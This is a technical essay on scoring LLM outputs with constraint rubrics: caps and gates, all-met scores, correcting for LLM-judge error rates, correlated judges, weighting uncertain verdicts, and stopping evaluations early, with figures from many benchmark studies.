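One of the gates requires the agent to leave the project's own tests unchanged. Failing a blocker typically caps the score at 60%. If C4 were a blocker with that cap, protocol A would score 60% instead of 72%. A protocol that scored 50% would keep that score after failing the blocker, so caps mostly affect texts that are otherwise strong.

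Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Caps lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 attempts, and gates reduced another 80 to zero. On one task, about how cancelling a job should interact with its outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 got zero on every attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Programs did nearly all the checking, and constraints that needed an LLM judge carried 0.85% of the total weight. The results are therefore more informative about the scoring rules than about judge errors.

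The rules changed the overall scores only modestly. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5, which came first with 67.3%, would have scored 3.7 points more, and GPT-6 Astra, second with 63.7%, would have gained 2.9. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would stay the same, but their own figures suggest that it would change near the bottom. Grok 4.6, which came last with 32.2%, lost 2.9 points to caps and gates. Without them it would have scored 35.1%, just ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max (34.7%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33.6%). The study couldn't reliably separate these three models, so the switch matters little for the leaderboard, but it shows that gates can decide a close comparison.

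*ClinConsensus* instead sets a threshold on the number of constraints met. Each of its medical cases has 30 constraints, and its main score gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10. But any 10 constraints meet the threshold, so a response can miss the most important one and still get credit. To keep a response that misses allocation concealment from scoring well, an evaluator needs a gate or a cap on C4.

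### Meeting every constraint at once

Under the strictest rule, a text scores 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so protocols A and B both score 0. The average of this score over many texts is the share of texts that meet every constraint. IFEval reported both this share and the average satisfaction rate, and the two were fairly close, partly because each prompt contained few instructions. The gap widens quickly as the number of constraints grows.

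Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly. The experiment gave 15 models short writing tasks with between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check exactly, such as avoiding a letter or writing a set number of paragraphs. Vasileva fixed the range of difficulty for each type, so that longer lists wouldn't simply contain harder constraints. With *k* constraints, the average share met was close to

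72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each extra constraint reduced the average share of constraints that models met to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met 41% of them on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. With eleven, they met all of them less than 2% of the time.

Vasileva attributes the collapse to failures accumulating across constraints, because a model that failed one constraint was only slightly more likely than usual to fail another. If failures are independent, the chance of meeting all eight constraints is the product of the chances of meeting each one. But raising the overall average of 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the actual 5.7%. This is probably because the average combines very different models. A model that meets each constraint 80% of the time would meet all eight about 17% of the time, while one at 30% almost never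 would, so a few strong models can account for most of the complete successes.

The small remaining correlation came largely from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. If a model writes the wrong number of sentences, it fails every constraint that relies on the sentence count, and an average counts that mistake several times. An all-met score counts it only once, so adding a duplicate constraint never changes that score as long as the verdicts are correct.

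The two measures also ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of constraints overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%, but Gemini met every constraint on 39.4% of tasks and Llama on only 12.4%, because Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer responses. Some of this difference may come from the test itself. Gemini put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, and when it didn't, the program graded the whole response, including any reasoning the model had written out. Still, a user who needed every constraint met would have done much better with Gemini, despite its lower average.

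These constraints are stricter than those in most rubrics, but even a model with a very high rate per constraint will often miss at least one. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all of them in 60% of texts with 10 constraints, 36% with 20 and 13% with 40. ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues' benchmark, has prompts across this range. In June 2026, the best model on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 40.4% of prompts. A model that met each constraint about 95% of the time, with independent failures, would get the same result on prompts with 19 constraints, the benchmark's median. The average alone would therefore make the benchmark look nearly solved, while the all-met score alone would suggest that the model failed most of what it was asked to do.

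An all-met score also hides differences between weaker models. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the four lowest-ranked models earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of attempts, which makes them look almost equally weak. Their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Among the strongest models, full credit is frequent enough to be informative. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned it on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can run several attempts and check them would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who has only one attempt and needs it to succeed on a familiar kind of task might reasonably choose GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower average.

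## How judge errors carry into the average

The scores given so far for protocols A and B are based on correct verdicts. A real judge marks some met constraints as unmet and some unmet ones as met. These errors shift the average by an amount that depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the share of constraints the texts actually meet.

Suppose the texts truly meet a share *p* of the constraints. The judge's "met" verdicts come partly from these, at the rate of its sensitivity, and partly from the unmet constraints it wrongly accepts. The observed satisfaction rate *q* is on average

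*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the result is:

| True rate | Met and marked met | Unmet but marked met | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The worst texts gain 8 points and the best lose 7, so a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 35. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that any imperfect judge of this kind overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge the two errors balance at a true rate of 67%, so the average of 0.70 comes out almost right even though 13% of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

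The formula simplifies to *q* = (1 − specificity) + *J* × *p*, where *J*, known as Youden's *J*, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A measured difference is therefore *J* times the true difference, here 0.7 times. Since *J* is also 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the measured difference would be about 89% of the true one with the best judge of research reports on RuVerBench, and about 3% with Llama-3.1-8B.

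Judge errors can shift the average substantially. For the systematic reviews that met about 63% of PRISMA's items, Qwen3-Max's error rates imply an observed rate of about 79%, while GPT-5's error rates, measured on a smaller sample, imply about 54%.

### When a text must pass every check

Judge errors distort an all-met score more than an average. If a protocol meets all ten constraints and the judge correctly marks each one as met 90% of the time, with independent errors, the protocol passes all ten checks only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), though its average is still around 90%. A protocol that meets only nine constraints passes all ten checks about 8% of the time, so a pass is fairly good evidence that a protocol is complete, but a failure is weak evidence that it is incomplete. Raising the judge's sensitivity to 99% raises the complete protocol's chance of passing to about 90%.

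Longer rubrics need an even more accurate judge. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and its errors are independent, a flawless model would get full marks only 38% of the time on a prompt with 19 constraints, the median for ComplexConstraints. That is slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's all-met score on the whole benchmark. The actual judge may well be more accurate, but an all-met score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the judge's sensitivity.

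### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 0.69 becomes (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 0.70. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

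The correction needs a calibration set, meaning constraints that have both a human verdict and the judge's verdict. The set must include enough unmet constraints to estimate specificity and enough met ones to estimate sensitivity. With *n* judge verdicts on the new texts, *m*₁ labelled met constraints and *m*₀ labelled unmet ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

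[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*²

More judge verdicts reduce only the first term. With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited verdicts, the judge in the table gives a corrected rate of 70% plus or minus about 7 points. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 labels bring the interval's full width below 10 points, but the corrected rate in that case is zero, so the lower half of the interval disappears.

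If people are labelling 200 constraints anyway, they could choose them at random and report the share met. That gives 70% plus or minus about 6 points, a slightly smaller margin of error than the corrected judge's. By Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before correction can beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge with 94.7% on both would improve on direct grading for true rates between about 7% and 93%.

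### When the correction fails

Dividing by *J* magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. With a very poor judge or very few labels, the corrected rate can fall below 0% or above 100%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected values above 100% in 30 of 35 cases. In 28 of them, the entire 95% interval was above 100%, so small samples probably don't fully explain the results. The labelled cases probably differed from the cases being scored.

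Error rates also vary between constraints. Qwen3-Max's specificity on PRISMA's item about displaying results was zero, so no correction could recover the true rate. Pooling sensitivity and specificity across constraints hides such items. If a judge always marked allocation concealment as present but made no other mistakes, protocol A would score 80% and protocol B 70%, and correcting both scores with the same pooled rates would leave A ahead.

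A tempting economy is to label one calibration set and reuse it for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the new texts are much better or worse than the labelled ones, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

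| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much more wrong, with an interval that excluded the truth. Separate corrections avoided the false confidence but were too imprecise to use. The last method, in the version Fiedler used, starts from the human verdicts and adjusts them:

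estimate = human rate on the labelled texts + λ × (judge's rate on the new texts − judge's rate on the labelled texts)

λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human verdicts instead of becoming extreme. In biology, this method got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead. On mathematics questions, where the true difference was only 0.3 points, it was clearly the best of these methods.

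Lee and colleagues found that the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, with λ fixed at 1, becomes biased when the labelled texts have a different true rate from the new ones. The safest design is therefore to label a random sample of the texts being scored, from every system in the comparison. Even then, the sample can be too small to show whether the systems differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two test conditions separately, using 48 labelled cases for each. The correction reduced the difference between them from 0.113 to 0.032, with an interval that included zero.

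### Errors that average away and errors that don't

With the judge from the table and independent errors, a protocol that truly meets seven of the ten constraints scores exactly 70% only about 40% of the time. Two such protocols get different scores in nearly three comparisons out of four. The random error in the average shrinks as the number of texts grows, and over a thousand protocols of this quality, the average is very close to 69%.

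The average settles at 69% instead of 70% because of systematic error in the judge's scores. Scoring more texts measures this error more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Majority voting doesn't fix it either, since voting removes occasional errors but not consistent misreadings.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Two small judges each graded 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people graded the same responses. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the human average at 0.28 and 0.34, and averaged 23 and 10 points too high. The people agreed closely with one another, so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. These judges are old and gave overall grades instead of verdicts, but the result is a good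 reason not to treat repeatability as accuracy.

### Resampling texts instead of verdicts

A confidence interval should show how much the average would vary with a different sample of texts. A common mistake is to treat every verdict as an independent observation, so that 65 texts with about 14 constraints each count as 931 observations. Verdicts on the same text tend to be correlated because the text has one author, one omission can violate several constraints, and a confusing passage can mislead the judge more than once.

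If each text has *k* constraints and verdicts on the same text have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times the value calculated by assuming independent verdicts. With 14 constraints and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.3, so the interval should be about 1.5 times as wide.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole texts. The evaluator randomly draws texts from the original sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is the same size, then recalculates the average using all the verdicts on each drawn text. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% confidence interval. When two systems answer the same tasks, the evaluator should resample tasks and keep both answers together, because a hard task lowers both scores.

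A corrected score also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs of points made by different reviewers of the same paper. The judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled 82 whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity consistent with those counts, and reapplied the correction. This method still assumes that the judge's error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

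### ResearcherBench under two judges

No interval of this kind covers the choice of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to regrade three research systems on ResearcherBench's 65 questions and 931 constraints, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with Gemini-3-Flash. The weighted satisfaction rates were:

| System | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | +11.8 |
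| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | +15.1 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | +3.9 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant under only one of them. Under Sonnet 4.5, the lead was 7.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 11.7. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it by randomly swapping the two systems' scores within questions 9,999 times, which gave a *p*-value of 0.003. Under Gemini-3-Flash, the lead was 3.9 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 9.7 and a *p*-value of 0.219.

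The two results don't contradict each other, since each estimate lies inside the other's interval. OpenAI's lead over Grok3 changed more strikingly, from about 4 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge to 15 with Gemini-3-Flash.

The judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 constraint checks, and Gemini-3-Flash was the more lenient judge in 75% of these. If it had been equally lenient towards every system, the gaps between systems would have been the same under both judges. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity had merely been constant across systems, one judge's scores would be a linear function of the other's, but the three pairs of scores are far from a straight line. This suggests that error rates differed between systems, as in Fiedler's biology test, though three systems with wide intervals are not conclusive. Gemini-3-Flash was even more lenient towards OpenAI's system than towards Google's,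 so simple favouritism towards Google's own system seems unlikely. There were no human verdicts to show which judge was more accurate.

The original ResearcherBench study, using the older Sonnet 3.5, placed OpenAI narrowly ahead of Gemini. When the leading systems are this close, an evaluator should report the gap under at least two judges, or have people judge the constraints on which the judges disagree.

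### Verdicts that follow the wording

Some systematic error may come from the constraint itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of HealthBench constraints, without the conversation or the response. The classifiers' balanced accuracy on constraints held back from training ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses.

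Much of this could be legitimate. Many HealthBench constraints describe faults that a decent response rarely commits, so the classifier has good reason to predict "not met" from their wording. Other constraints are harder to meet. Some also recur across conversations, so the classifier may have seen almost the same sentence in training.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of judge error. For each of 493 constraints, a model wrote one response meant to satisfy the constraint and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the right verdict on both responses in only 37.7% of pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%. These results imply a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 60%, or a *J* of about 0.2. Bagaria and colleagues checked the responses by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the constraint as intended.

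Reversing the constraint while keeping the same response changed the judge's verdict in just 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. Usually the judge answered "not met" both times. The judge was a small 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about today's best judges, and the study doesn't establish that the constraint's wording caused the verdicts. The test is easy to repeat with a new judge. If verdicts depend more on the constraint's wording than on the response, every system gets a similar score, and the average understates real differences between systems.

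### Errors that judges share

Agreement between two judges can overstate their accuracy when they make the same errors, and it is often the only evidence of accuracy an evaluator has. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of constraints, and both are wrong on the same 8%. They disagree on only 4%, so an evaluator who used one as the answer key for the other would estimate its accuracy at 96% instead of 90%. Corrections based on that estimate would be too small.

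Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of LLM judges with cheap decision models suggests this worry is realistic. The LLM judges repeated 96% of the decision model Jev's most confident errors. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, comes from another company and has a different underlying model, but the LLM judges still repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The overlap with Jev stayed at about 95% or above with more reasoning or more expensive LLM judges.

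The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts graded mainly on multi-level scales. On one set of dialogues, a version of kappa was 0.61 among the judges and 0.35 between the judges and the human labels. Unstated grading conventions could explain this gap, as they could Jev's confident errors, so the result is weaker evidence about clear yes/no constraints.

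Shared errors limit how much a cascade of judges can improve on its best member. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge handles every constraint and passes the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive judge. The cascade can beat the expensive judge only if the cheap one is right on some constraints that the expensive one would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from recorded verdicts. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, no cascade using the low-cost LLM judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. On most sets, though, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

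The Decider was a partial exception. On a set of learners' essays, it matched the accuracy of individual human graders, at about 51%, while the best LLM judge reached 30%. So some judges do make different mistakes, but an evaluator can find that out only by comparing their verdicts with human ones.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

An evaluator can reduce the influence of doubtful verdicts before calculating the average, instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each constraint with six paraphrases of the same prompt. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the split between answers measures the judge's doubt. If five of six answers are "met", the doubt score is 1/6.

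The method converts this score into a weight by *conformal calibration*, which compares a new case with labelled ones. For each of about 2,000 labelled verdicts, it calculates the distance between the share of "met" answers and the correct label (1 for met, 0 for unmet). The weight for the new verdict is

weight = (1 + number of labelled cases with a distance at least as large as the doubt score) / (number of labelled cases + 1)

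A five-to-one verdict has a doubt score of 1/6. If 299 of 1,999 labelled cases have a distance of 1/6 or more, the verdict's weight is (299 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or 0.15. A unanimous verdict always has a weight of 1, because its doubt score is zero and every labelled case has a distance of zero or more. The weights for each text are then scaled to add up to 1.

Pan and colleagues prove that the probability that a verdict is both correct and given a weight of α or less is at most α. The proof requires the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means they could have come from the same random draw. This result limits how often the method gives a correct verdict too little weight, but not how often it gives a wrong verdict full weight. If a judge makes the same mistake about a constraint under all six prompts, its wrong verdict still gets full weight.

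The main test was whether the weighted score picked the response that people preferred from a pair. These are the accuracies with equal weights and with the new weights:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0% → 80.2% | 79.1% → 81.9% | 80.3% → 81.8% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% → 69.8% | 60.9% → 69.2% | 63.0% → 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% → 79.2% | 74.4% → 78.6% | 73.1% → 75.7% |
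| RewardBench, hard chat | 76.6% → 81.0% | 78.2% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 78.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62.5% → 75.9% | 67.9% → 72.1% | 73.0% → 76.9% |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen comparisons. In most of them, taking the majority of the six answers but keeping equal weights produced much smaller gains, so the weighting itself seems to help. But accuracy stayed low when the rubrics were poor. When a language model wrote the RubricBench constraints, DeepSeek's accuracy was 50.1% with equal weights and 51.5% with the new ones.

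Choosing the better of two responses is also different from measuring how much of a standard a text meets. Suppose a protocol gets a unanimous "met" on two constraints and a five-to-one "not met" on concealment. With equal weights it scores 67%. The weights above reduce concealment to 0.15 because the verdict was split, which raises the score to 2/2.15, or 93%. The failure on concealment then barely affects the score, and a protocol could benefit from being vague. For a methodological standard, it would be safer to keep the original weight and have a person review the split verdict.

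The method also produced better models when Pan and colleagues used its scores as training rewards. After 150 training steps, Qwen 3 8B won 76.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, against 61.9% after training with equal weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy was 65.7% against 55.1%. However, training changes the responses, so they may stop resembling the labelled cases that the proof relies on. Pan and colleagues suggest recalibrating the weights periodically during training.

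## Stopping the checks early

"Early stopping" means ending a process before its planned end because of the results so far. When the texts are fixed, evaluators can save judging effort in four ways. They can stop checking a text once it fails a constraint, stop collecting votes on a verdict, stop sampling once the average is precise enough, or stop adding judges to a panel. The term also covers stopping the revision of a text or the training of a model, where the texts keep changing.

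### Stopping at the first failed constraint

If the judge checks constraints one at a time, the evaluator can stop at the first "not met". Programmers call this short-circuiting. Suppose a text meets each of *k* constraints with probability *p*, independently of the others. The judge always makes the first check, makes the second with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of checks is therefore

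1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*k* − 1) = (1 − *p*^*k*) / (1 − *p*)

If a text has a probability *p* = 0.7 of satisfying each of ten constraints, independently of the others, stopping at the first failure takes about 3.2 checks on average, a saving of about two-thirds. With *p* = 0.95 the average is 8.0, so the method saves much less on good texts.

If a text has to meet every constraint to pass, or if the failed constraint is a gate, the saving costs nothing, because no later verdict could rescue the text. A satisfaction rate calculated at the stopping point is nearly meaningless, though. Protocols A and B both meet seven of the ten constraints in the earlier example, but their rates at the first failure depend on the order of the list:

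| Order of checks | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to C10 | Stops at C4 with 3 of 4 met (75%) | Stops at C5 with 4 of 5 met (80%) |
| C10 to C1 | Stops at C9 with 1 of 2 met (50%) | Stops at C10 with 0 of 1 met (0%) |

Averaging over many texts doesn't fix this. With *p* = 0.7, the rates at the stopping point average about 49%, because the judge stops right after the first failure in every text that has one. Pooling all the checks would give the correct 70%, but only because every constraint in this calculation is equally hard. The judge would also reach the tenth constraint in only 4% of texts, so the evaluator would learn very little about how often the texts omit a data-sharing plan.

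Stopping at the first failure can require more checks overall when someone is going to repair the text. Protocol A fails C4, C8 and C9. If the author fixes one fault each time the checks stop, it takes four rounds of 4, 8, 9 and 10 checks, or 31 in total. Running all ten checks, fixing the three faults and running all ten again takes 20.

When an evaluator needs only a pass/fail decision, it can stop at the first failure, so the best order starts with checks that need little compute or are likely to fail. If texts meet one constraint 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, starting with the harder one takes 1.5 checks on average, and starting with the easier one takes 1.9. A word count takes almost no compute, so it can go before anything that needs a judge.

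If the judge wrongly marks a check "not met", the evaluation stops and the later checks are not run. To make this less likely, the evaluator could require a second "not met" on the same check before stopping. If the judge correctly recognizes 90% of met checks and its errors are independent, this raises a flawless protocol's chance of passing ten checks from 35% to 90%, but it also lets more real failures through.

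The stopping point can be a useful result when the checks follow a meaningful order, such as time. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which tests chatbots in long mental health conversations, a judge checks each reply against a list of boundary violations and ends the conversation at the first one. The time to the first violation measures how long the chatbot kept to its limits. This is only partly comparable to stopping a rubric early, because the conversation ends along with the checking. Someone chose the order of the rubric's criteria, so "Failed at C4" is not a comparable measure of a protocol.

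### Stopping the vote on a verdict

An evaluator who plans five votes on a constraint can stop once three agree, because any remaining votes can't change the majority. If each vote is independently correct 80% of the time, this takes 3.6 votes on average.

*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the same rule for questions with many possible answers. Voting stops once only one answer can still win. For example, an answer with one vote can't catch a rival with five if only three calls remain. With a budget of 16 calls per question, this rule saved 28% to 30% of calls and left every final answer unchanged. It relies only on counting, so it works even if the votes influence one another. But on a yes/no verdict it can never save more than half the calls, and the settled answer may still be wrong.

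To stop sooner, the evaluator must accept some risk that later votes would have reversed the majority. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that risk with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Let *q* be the share of votes the leading verdict would get if voting went on forever. Before any votes, the method treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *v*₁ votes for the leading verdict and *v*₂ against it, *q* has a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution. Voting stops when the probability that *q* is above one half reaches 0.95.

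For *n* unanimous votes, the density of this distribution is (*n* + 1)*q*ⁿ, and the probability works out as

1 − (1/2)^(*n* + 1)

Three unanimous votes give 1 − 1/16, or 93.8%, which isn't enough. Four give 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. When the votes are split, the rule asks for more:

| Votes for and against | Probability that *q* > 1/2 | Stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 93.8% | no |
| 4–0 | 96.9% | yes |
| 5–1 | 93.8% | no |
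| 6–1 | 96.5% | yes |
| 7–2 | 94.5% | no |
| 8–2 | 96.7% | yes |

With a budget of five votes, simple counting is quicker because it can stop at 3–0, so the Beta rule is worth using only with larger budgets. Aggarwal and colleagues allowed up to 40 samples per question on most of their reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 10 on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Models have changed a lot since 2023, and these samples were answers to problems rather than verdicts on constraints, so the saving may differ when current models judge constraints.

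The 96.9% is the probability that the judge would keep giving the same majority, whether or not that majority is correct. A judge that is right 10% of the time gives four wrong votes in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the rule then stops with high confidence in the wrong verdict.

The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent. Votes from different models often aren't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391. The number of independent votes that carry the same information as *k* correlated ones is

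*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

By this formula, nine judges' votes are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Four unanimous votes from such models are equivalent to fewer than two independent votes, and even two independent votes that agree would bring the Beta rule only to 87.5%. People often disagree on the difficult items used here, so judges may share fewer mistakes on clearly written constraints. Still, an evaluator should measure how often the members of a mixed panel make the same mistakes before applying the 0.95 threshold to it.

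Checking the count after every vote also risks stopping on a majority that arose by chance. If a judge is equally likely to vote either way, its first four votes will agree 12.5% of the time, and the rule will then assign 96.9% confidence to a majority that doesn't exist. *CITE* (2026) offers a stricter test, whose error limit holds whenever the sampling stops. But it confirms a majority less often than a test with a fixed number of samples, by up to 8.7 percentage points in the paper's experiments with language models.

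### Stopping once the estimate is precise

An evaluator who wants an average can keep sampling until the uncertainty is small enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's software package for this. It is meant for evaluations that give a model the same items several times. The software determines when to stop repeating a single item and when to stop testing a whole group of items, such as one model's results on one task.

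For yes/no results, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each item *i* has its own pass rate θᵢ, and

log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σ*z*ᵢ

where μ is the typical level for the group, σ is how much the items differ, and *z*ᵢ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The number of passes on an item is binomial with rate θᵢ. Before seeing data, the model gives μ a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and σ an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Because all the items share μ and σ, an item with few attempts borrows information from the others, and its estimate moves towards the group's.

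The software regularly recalculates the average of the θᵢ and its 97% credible interval, the range that contains the average with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 0.05 means roughly plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. A fallback rule also stops testing if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

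Pilditch tried the rule in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, a model made about 2,000 attempts, ten for each of roughly 200 items. The software completed every run and recorded where the rule would have stopped it, so the full and shortened results came from the same answers.

| Kind of score | Average share of attempts saved | Range |
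|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 73.3% | 59–84% |
| Grades from 0 to 10 | 75.0% | 57–92% |
| Continuous | 95.1% | 93–97% |

Across all nine settings, the savings ranged from 57% to 97%, and the scores from stopping early differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. In a stricter item-by-item comparison, the two were equivalent in six settings and the result was inconclusive in three. With all nine settings pooled, the average difference was 0.03 points.

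The percentage saved depends on how many attempts were originally planned. GPT-4o's results on GPQA Diamond reached the required precision after 815 attempts, or about four passes through the 198 questions. Stopping there saves 59% of the attempts in a ten-pass plan, but none in a one-pass plan. The continuous scores needed only 54 to 142 attempts because each score carries more information than a yes or no. The method is attractive for grading by constraints because it could use a text's satisfaction rate as a continuous score.

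Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, since a short run of failures can look like proof that a model can't do something. By default, if the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the fallback rule five times stricter. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, testing without this safeguard stopped after 120 attempts, with an estimate of 2.7%. With the safeguard, testing continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%. However, that simulation turned the safeguard on below 10%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it at the default of 1%.

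The safeguard applies only when the success rate is near zero, because Pilditch considers rare successes more important than rare failures when testing what a model can do. An evaluator grading protocols may instead care more about rare failures, such as the few protocols that don't meet the constraint on allocation concealment when almost all do. Recording a failure to meet the constraint as a "success" would make the safeguard apply to these cases.

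Optstop also needs the items in random order. If the easy ones come first, testing may stop before the hard ones appear. The evaluation framework it plugs into can shuffle the items, but doesn't by default.

The interval describes the average over the items already tested, so repeating those items narrows the interval even though new items might give a different average. This probably explains why 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time in Pilditch's simulations. Half of the estimate's variance came from which items the simulation drew, and an interval that ignored that half would contain the true rate about 82% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the indirect way the model targets the population average. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will do on future protocols learns more from testing new protocols than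 from repeating verdicts on the old ones.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a precision rule to new examples instead of repeats. It used the records of 206 vision-language models on a leaderboard, scored by an LLM judge. A 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 points needed a fifth of the examples, plus or minus 2 points needed about 30%, and plus or minus 1.5 points needed about half. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so each further gain needs more examples than the last.

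Stopping early saves much less when the models have similar scores. For pairs of leading models that differed by more than 2 points, Arviv and colleagues could usually skip at least 60% of the examples, but pairs within 1.2 points typically needed all of them. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of efficient benchmarking methods, that testing in stages can also take longer from start to finish, because each stage has to wait for the one before it.

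### Stopping the search for more judges

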